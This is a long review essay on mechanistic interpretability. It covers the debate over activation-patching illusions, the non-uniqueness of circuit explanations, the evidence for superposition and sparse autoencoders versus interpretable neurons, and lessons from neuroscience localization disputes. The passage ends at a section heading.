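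Patching can make a network give the answer for another input without changing the neuron that normally carries the signal. This can happen in a network with three hidden neurons that hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first has an output weight of 0 and the second is 0 for every input. If a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation for 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two neurons, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

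Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They did not reject the search method, because they also used it to find a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that passed the same checks. Patching along that direction removed 140.7 per cent of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. When they left out the part of the direction that the name movers ignore, patching still removed 127.5 per cent.

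Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They had developed the search method, and they regard such directions as real facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They argued that even the third neuron in the toy network would count as illusory under the test, because removing the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the output is 1.8 only if the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), isn't rescaled. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula of Makelov and colleagues requires, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. Rescaling has the same effect on the supposedly illusory diagonal, so the toy network can't settle the argument. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the toy network's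 labels artificial.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half the logit difference, even if the answer stays the same.

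The two groups disagreed less about the model itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got nearly the same results, with patches changing the answer about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Neither group thinks the model normally gets the order of the names from this MLP. They still disagree about whether the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that usually cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. But they admit that there is no settled definition of a true mechanistic explanation.

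The reply also qualified the original circuit. In layer 8, the two S-inhibition heads mattered most for passing on the name order, which agrees with the 2022 account. But patching either head alone never changed the answer as intended, and patching both did so less than 20 per cent of the time. The information seems to be spread across the layer's heads, with these two carrying the most.

### How many explanations fit equally well?

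Lin and Liu describe the wider problem as "validation is not identification". A circuit can pass its tests even though a different circuit would have passed too. Nobody can check every alternative in GPT-2, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

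They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted their activations. They also started from two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on the activations, and there were 159 such fits in total.

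As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

These counts overstate how many of the explanations differ, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. The networks are also far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

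Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique, since several may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. They suggest that this resolves the dispute over subspace patching, because a direction can be useful for changing the output without describing how the model normally computes it. Researchers who want to understand the mechanism need stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every part they leave out. In these experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. A unique explanation may also be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

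### A dispute that researchers resolved

Conflicting explanations can also turn out to be compatible. The two contradictory papers mentioned earlier, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), studied small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. According to Lan and colleagues, a 2025 paper by a different Wu and colleagues found both partly right and reconciled their results within one framework.

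The task probably helped, because a small group operation can be written out as a complete table of inputs and answers. Researchers don't have to argue about which prompts belong to it or what the network should do with them. The IOI task depends on a choice of templates, and its circuit also depends on the choice of ablation. Makelov's and Wu's groups obtained nearly the same numbers but had no shared standard for what to conclude from them.

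### Which claims about the circuit survive

The claim about the heads has held up best. In GPT-2 small, an identifiable minority of attention heads accounts for much of the model's choice between the names, and the name movers copy the name they attend to. Tests on new sentences and a separate search method pointed to many of the same heads. The heads' roles are less neatly divided than the original classes suggest, since several heads share each role and others can take it over.

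The 87 per cent score comes from one kind of ablation, averaged over one set of templates, so other researchers should not quote it as a general measure of how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. The three-step algorithm fairly summarises what the model does when only one name is repeated. When both names are repeated, the model weighs one repetition against the other, and researchers understand only part of how it does this.

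Little evidence supports extending the circuit to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the names.

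## Does the evidence for superposition and sparse features still stand?

The indirect-object circuit consists of whole attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so anyone who wants to explain the layer must first decide how to divide it into parts. Since about 2020 most researchers have assumed that superposition makes single neurons the wrong unit, and many have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better ones.

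In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped supply the early evidence for this view, withdrew his interpretation of that evidence. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that the best-known examples were errors and that researchers can understand most neurons as they are. He makes a good case about the examples, but the evidence about neurons in language models is newer and more mixed. Superposition is a broader hypothesis, and much of it could still be true even if he is right on both points.

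### One neuron and one circuit

The examples come from *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which studied InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that sorts photographs into categories. Many of its neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous of these, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

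A neuron like that might just reflect poor learning. The team suspected something more systematic because of a circuit involving different neurons. One neuron detected cars by combining detectors for windows, bodywork and wheels. In the next layer, its signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network had evidently separated cars from everything else, and then seemed to mix them up again. Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and later layers could use the overall pattern of activity to distinguish them. They called this superposition.

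The circuit was one example from one image model. Cammarata now writes that it was the only such example the team showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. Many readers still came to treat it as the general explanation of polysemantic neurons.

### How features can share space

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical basis by training very small networks. Their main example compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

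h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and only two numbers in h, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

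A simplified version with five arrows of length 1 shows why rarity matters. The network checks whether a feature is present by measuring how far h points along that feature's arrow. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces false readings on the others.

| Feature | Reading when only feature 1 is present | Reading when features 1 and 3 are present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
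| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, its output correctly shows only feature 1 in the first case. In the second case, it shows feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. Overlap therefore causes few errors when features rarely occur together, but many when they often do.

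These experiments showed that small networks use superposition under fairly natural conditions. Elhage and colleagues made the weaker claim that this is a reason to think real models may use it too. The compressed layer in their main example has directions but no neurons, so it is more like the residual stream than an MLP. They also found polysemantic neurons in another toy network, which computed absolute values, but in real models, superposition in the residual stream and superposition in MLPs need separate evidence.

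### What sparse autoencoders added

If networks overlap their features, a method that pulls them apart should produce something easier to understand. For an activation x, an SAE computes feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c), x̂ = W₂f + b.

Training the SAE minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises error in reconstructing the activation, the second penalises total feature strength, and the constant λ sets the balance between them.

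*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for how well a single hypothesis explained when they were active. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

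In one small model, SAE features were much easier to name than neurons, and in a large model, some features changed behaviour in the expected way. Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have found all of Claude's concepts. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a feature in the largest SAE.

*The Story So Far*, a popular account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further than the 2023 paper by describing its result as the discovery of how networks encode concepts. In its example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 "chair". Bricken and colleagues started from the hypothesis that networks encode concepts in this way, and showed that a method based on it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), produced readable features. This supports the hypothesis, but an SAE might also produce readable features from a network that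 encodes concepts differently.

### Trouble for sparse autoencoders

Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a fixed set of units. If they do, a larger SAE should contain the features of a smaller one plus some rarer ones. The researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. About a third of the larger SAE's features carried information the smaller one had missed. Most of the rest represented information the smaller one already had, often divided more finely. The features themselves could also be broken down. Another SAE, trained on these features, split one for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and fame. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the size the researcher chooses for it.

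Researchers have also challenged the usual way of scoring features, in which a language model describes each feature and the score measures how well that description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and obtained scores similar to those for trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists this result alongside comparable ones for probes and other methods. A random network's activations still depend on which word it receives, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "bank" and is easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept, although a particular feature may pass other tests, such as steering.

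Another problem is how much an SAE leaves out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the change in loss, the standard measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed in reply that this seemed true, though he thought the conversion to compute was hard to do accurately.

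Nanda's team then tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of recognising harmful requests, including kinds absent from the classifier's training data. In results from March 2025, an ordinary probe on the raw activations was close to perfect. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority, and by December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

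The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage, because the probe had labelled examples of the exact concept in question, while the SAE had to have found that concept without labels. Peng and colleagues (2025) defended SAEs on these grounds, arguing that they are poor tools for acting on known concepts but useful for discovering unknown ones. Nanda had also guessed, in his reply to Bushnaq, that SAEs could be useful despite their errors. Both were defending SAEs as tools, and the idea that SAE features are the network's own units has had less support since Leask's results.

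### What Cammarata says the team misread

The most detailed press account of how Cammarata reinterpreted the two image-model examples is 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. In 2020 the usual way to see what a neuron responds to was to synthesise an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the synthetic images tended to fill with whiskers and fur whatever the neuron's role. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed it.

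On this reading, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including many dogs and cars, and pass the signal to later circuits for both.

Cammarata adds a stronger argument against the 2020 account. If the network had stored the car signal among dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should read that particular combination to recover the signal. He reports that none does. This failed prediction is better evidence than a new label for the neuron, because people can be as wrong about "V shape" as they were about "cat or car".

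That leaves InceptionV1's last layer, where the original team could interpret almost no neurons. Cammarata blames the network's architecture. He retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds.

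高 describes a more extreme version of this test. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the layer. Superposition seemed to predict that each of the ten neurons would respond to a jumble of features, but they stayed readable. One neuron responded to curves and rings that ten separate neurons had previously divided by angle.

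The retraining shows that a network can do the same job without a messy last layer, but the original layer may still have been messy. Cammarata says that the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. The ten-neuron result may also be weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because overlap in the toy models helps with features that rarely occur together, and curves and circles are common in photographs. A similar constraint on a layer that represents many rare, specific concepts would be a harder test.

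### When are two things related?

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. A neuron starts with one function and adds others, each related to the one before. In a language model, a neuron that detected the sound "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

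A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, then moves to yellow things, round things, the dogs found in flower fields, and finally broccoli. If each link only has to seem reasonable afterwards, very few combinations of concepts will count as arbitrary. Watching the neuron develop during training, as Cammarata says he has done, is a better test because the links have to appear in the right order. It would also help to know how often people find an equally plausible chain for a random set of concepts.

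The same question affects his most quoted number. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The term "pole" is needed because a neuron in most recent models multiplies two numbers:

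activation = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two different readings of the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Since u can be negative, so can the activation, and a strongly negative value may have a different role from a strongly positive one. Each sign is a pole.

Cammarata says in a note that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. He had removed the figure but restored it because early reviewers wanted some estimate. Tools can also make a neuron seem to have unrelated functions when it doesn't. One neuron for the Titanic appeared to have several until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it covered only the preceding text.

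The results still differ greatly from those of 2023, when Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure and the median neuron in Bricken's study scored 0. But the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become.

### Tests on language models

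Other researchers had been returning to neurons before the essay appeared. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. Researchers had accepted the reconstruction errors of SAEs partly because they expected neurons to be much worse, so this finding weakened the case for SAEs without relying on anyone's judgement about what a neuron means.

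Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) named in advance three results that would have counted against interpreting models through their neurons: that single neurons rarely have identifiable roles, that the inputs producing their extreme values are too varied for any short description, or that descriptions can't predict when they fire. They tested for these results in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few small MLPs chosen from a large set.

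When researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which let a judge model tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. Where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

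Distinguishing text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is fairly easy, so the simulation result is better evidence of how precise the descriptions are. Tigges and colleagues also limit their conclusion to strong activations and accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their definition of success differs from the older one, since they mainly ask whether a neuron has few computational roles and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

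*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, similarly shifts the focus from what activates a neuron to what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, even though it adds the same word in both cases.

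A neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If it stored both cats and cars, it should tend to write both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. This is more direct evidence against overlap in neurons than a high share of good labels. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. This agrees with the later work on factual recall, which found that facts are spread out rather than kept in one place.

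In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAE features had in DeepMind's test. But steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### Fewer in proportion, more in number

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5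 per cent in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose.

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

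Both trends are real. The share matters when comparing neurons with SAE features, but the number matters when tracing how a model arrived at one word, because 286,000 well-labelled neurons are still far too many to read.

The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8 per cent, but they left another expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together instead lowered it to 12 per cent. As Bushnaq pointed out for SAEs, a percentage rise in loss doesn't by itself show how much ability a model has lost.

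In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. A neuron that receives only one kind of token will look specialised whatever it does. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this effect in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The 90 per cent estimate needs a separate test, because a neuron can be needed without being readable, and inneratom-ai planned a labelling study for this.

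testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked what texts Goodfire had used. A description that works on ordinary writing may fail on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, or on attempts to get round its safeguards. Researchers would most like to understand a model in just those situations, because its behaviour there is hardest to predict from the text alone.

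### Is superposition false?

Much of the argument over the essay confuses polysemantic neurons with superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are one possible sign of this, but a network could have interpretable neurons and still represent many more features than dimensions in its residual stream, which is usually narrower than its MLPs.

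Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do, and that overlap everywhere would produce too much interference, of the kind in the pentagon example. She also notes that a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs were using superposition to do extra computation, one would expect more parts than neurons.

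Researchers at Anthropic were still building on the hypothesis two months before the essay. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that neurons are polysemantic, but they mainly study a problem that would remain even if neurons were readable. When many features share a narrow residual stream, two that never occur together can still have a large weight between them, so someone reading the weights would see a connection that does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model to study such weights directly.

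Another challenge is to the assumption that features are directions, on which both SAEs and the usual definition of superposition rely. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third task. Neither should happen if a vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents the amount of that concept. These results show that a successful steering experiment, including one with an SAE feature, is weaker evidence that a direction represents a concept than it seems. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that models ordinarily use directions this way.

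Cammarata writes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that the field misread the evidence that persuaded it. This is a narrower claim than some of his readers assumed. The toy networks in Elhage's 2022 paper still behave as reported, but the evidence that superposition also occurs in the neurons of real models is now weaker, because the car circuit had been the main published example.

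### How the revision reached readers

Cammarata published the essay on a Goodfire website in mid-October 2026. It is labelled as an informal research essay and a working hypothesis, but its title is unhedged. Goodfire's technical paper came out nearly four weeks later, on 10 November, so the claims about language models had spread widely before other researchers could examine the data behind them.

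The press coverage left out some of the qualifications. 高's headline says 99 per cent of neurons are clearly visible, but that figure applies only to the last layer of the improved vision models. The article quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who called the essay an important moment in the history of science. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire therefore had a commercial interest in the essay's reception, which is a reason to want tests from outside the company.

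Specialists were less enthusiastic about the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

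Potts's description fits the essay's broadest claims better than it fits the car circuit, for which Cammarata reports a specific failed prediction. Since the November papers, "hunch" also understates the evidence on neurons. Hilton's objection has weakened less. His percentage and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, because a researcher can label most of a model's neurons correctly and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts part of this objection. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

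The later corrections have reached far fewer people. The 23-model study, which bears directly on the essay's title, appeared on LessWrong on 28 November and received no comments there in its first days.

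## How did neuroscience respond when its localization findings weakened?

Neuroscientists have spent decades revising popular claims about what particular parts of the brain do. Since the 1990s, many of these claims have come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, while a person does a task. Like a probe, a scan shows that brain activity correlates with a task, but not that the task depends on that activity. To test whether it does, neuroscientists study patients with brain damage or stimulate the brain electrically, the rough equivalents of ablation and patching.

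When well-known findings weakened, the original measurements mostly held up, but researchers narrowed or gave up their interpretations. They changed one of the statistical habits behind weak findings within about three years, but hardly changed others.

### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti, Vittorio Gallese and colleagues in Parma were recording from F5, an area of the monkey brain that helps control grasping. Some cells fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched a person do so. The team called them mirror neurons and proposed that they let the monkey understand the action it saw. Within a decade, other scientists and popular writers were using mirror neurons to explain empathy, autism and speech in humans, according to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024).

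*Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (Hickok, 2009) is the best-known critique. Hickok accepted that mirror neurons existed and made up 17 per cent of the cells sampled in the most detailed early study. But he found four different definitions of "action understanding" in the literature, all vague. He also pointed out that nobody had tested the theory directly in monkeys. If area F5 provides understanding, disabling it should make a monkey worse at recognising actions as well as at grasping. Researchers had shown that disabling it impaired grasping but had never reported an effect on recognition.

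Rizzolatti and Craighero had already argued that such a test wasn't feasible, partly because the mirror system covers several areas and the brain has other ways of recognising actions. Backup heads cause the same problem for ablation, because the absence of a deficit may only mean that something else took over. Hickok countered that if another system can work out what an action means, the cells in F5 may simply receive its output. Other cells in F5 respond to the sight of objects, but nobody concludes that monkeys recognise objects there.

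Studies of human patients tested the theory more directly. In one study of 21 people who had trouble performing skilled movements after brain damage, seven could still recognise gestures normally. Performance and recognition were correlated at about 0.5 across the group, so the correlation alone would have supported the theory. In another study, a patient used objects perfectly but recognised only 20 per cent of actions.

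Some of Hickok's other evidence was less decisive. Watching someone move an index finger normally primes the muscles of the viewer's own index finger. Experimenters reversed this by training people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Hickok took this to mean that the "mirror" response is a learned association. *Learning to understand others' actions* (2010) replied that the cells could acquire their responses by learning and still contribute to understanding. That seems right, since knowing how a response arose doesn't tell us what the brain uses it for.

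Heyes and Catmur reviewed the next decade of research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* They concluded that brain areas with mirror neurons help to process the simpler aspects of an action, such as the type of grip, but not to infer intentions. They found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements, but none that faulty mirror neurons cause autism. The claim that survived is narrower and more precise than the original.

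The term "mirror neuron" fared worse than the cells it names. Nautilus reports that papers with the term in their titles fell from more than 300 in 2013 to fewer than 150 in 2020. Gallese blames self-censorship by researchers who fear that the term will get a paper rejected, and some researchers now write "action activation network" instead. Title counts don't distinguish research that stopped from research that continued under another name. Renaming also makes it unlikely that someone who learned about mirror neurons in 2005 will find the later results.

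### The amygdala as the fear centre

The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, became known as the fear centre largely through experiments on rats. In these experiments, a rat hears a tone followed by a mild shock and learns to freeze at the tone alone. Joseph LeDoux helped trace the circuit through the amygdala that makes this learning possible, and like others he called it the fear system. In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) wrote that doing so "was a mistake that has led to much confusion".

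LeDoux's data had not changed, but he objected to the word "fear" because the circuit detects threats and triggers defensive responses, whereas most people take "fear" to mean a conscious feeling, and one can occur without the other. People with damage to the amygdala don't develop the bodily response to a tone paired with shocks, but they remember the pairing. People with damage to the hippocampus, which supports conscious memory, develop the response but don't remember the pairing. Threatening pictures shown too briefly to notice can also produce bodily responses in people who report no feeling. LeDoux proposed "threat conditioning" for the procedure and "defensive survival circuit" for the brain system, and wanted to keep "fear" for the feeling.

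He also asked several leading researchers what they had meant by the word. The four who replied said they had never meant a conscious feeling. Specialists had therefore been using a technical definition while journalists, the public and scientists in other fields understood the everyday one. LeDoux held the specialists responsible for this.

A woman known as S.M. provided a test of the popular claim that the amygdala is the brain's fear center. A rare genetic disease had destroyed her amygdala, and horror films, snakes and spiders hardly frightened her. Feinstein and colleagues expected her to show little fear when she breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a sense of suffocation. But Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* reported in 2013 that S.M. and two other patients with the disease panicked, and felt more fear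 than 12 healthy volunteers did.

Three patients are enough to refute the claim that all fear requires the amygdala, but they don't show that the amygdala is unimportant, since S.M. still reacted little to snakes. Feinstein's team distinguished external threats, for which the amygdala seems to matter, from alarm signals inside the body. Other brain areas may also have adapted over the years of illness, so a healthy brain might rely on the amygdala more than these patients' brains did.

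LeDoux's new vocabulary has only partly caught on. Many researchers still write "fear conditioning", and Michael Fanselow, one of the four who had replied to him, later argued publicly against treating the feeling and the defensive response as separate systems. Even so, it is rare for a scientist so closely identified with a finding to say in print that its name misled people and to offer a replacement.

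### The face area that survived

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that a patch on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to faces than to other objects in 12 of 15 people. They called it the fusiform face area. Four years later James Haxby's team challenged the idea that the brain handles faces in a dedicated area. Six people looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses and several kinds of object. The researchers compared the overall pattern of activity in one half of the data with the pattern in the other half, instead of looking for the most active voxels. They could identify which of two categories a person had been viewing in 96 per cent of comparisons. The method was nearly as accurate when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to those categories.

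Haxby concluded that the brain represents faces and objects through overlapping patterns spread over a wide area. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, maintained that face perception has a specialised network that it shares with few if any other functions. This dispute resembles the one over single neurons and superposition, and Haxby's method has the same weakness as a probe.

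Isabel Gauthier accepted that the fusiform face area was special but disagreed about its function. In *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account of its Specialization*, Gauthier (2017) contrasts Kanwisher's account with her own, in which the area serves expertise in telling similar things apart and responds to faces because nearly everyone is expert in them. Researchers have tested this by training people to recognise Greebles, a family of invented objects, and checking whether the area then responds to them more strongly. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (2023) describes the argument as still open, and its full title raises the difficulty that Greebles may look like faces.

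Electrical stimulation could test whether the area affects what people see. Medical Xpress (2012) reported an experiment by Josef Parvizi and colleagues on a man who had electrodes in his brain for medical reasons. When they stimulated two sites half an inch apart, the researcher's face seemed to turn into someone else's, while other body parts and objects looked the same. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes another patient, who had three sites that responded selectively to faces. Stimulating one of them caused distortions, but stimulating the other two, a centimetre away, did not. A selective response therefore doesn't guarantee that changing activity at that site will change perception, just as a strong trace of a fact in one layer of GPT-J didn't predict how well an edit there would work.

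The fusiform face area also turned out to have more parts than its name suggests. In *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) outlined more than 4,000 face-selective regions by hand in 1,053 people and found two separate regions in 68.76 per cent of hemispheres.

Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, credits the paper's influence less to its finding than to its method. A short scan first locates the region in each person, and the researcher then tests that region with new data. The method gave her critics something definite to test, which nobody had for "action understanding". It also used separate data to choose the region and to measure it, unlike many other brain-imaging studies of the time.

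### A salmon and three million analyses

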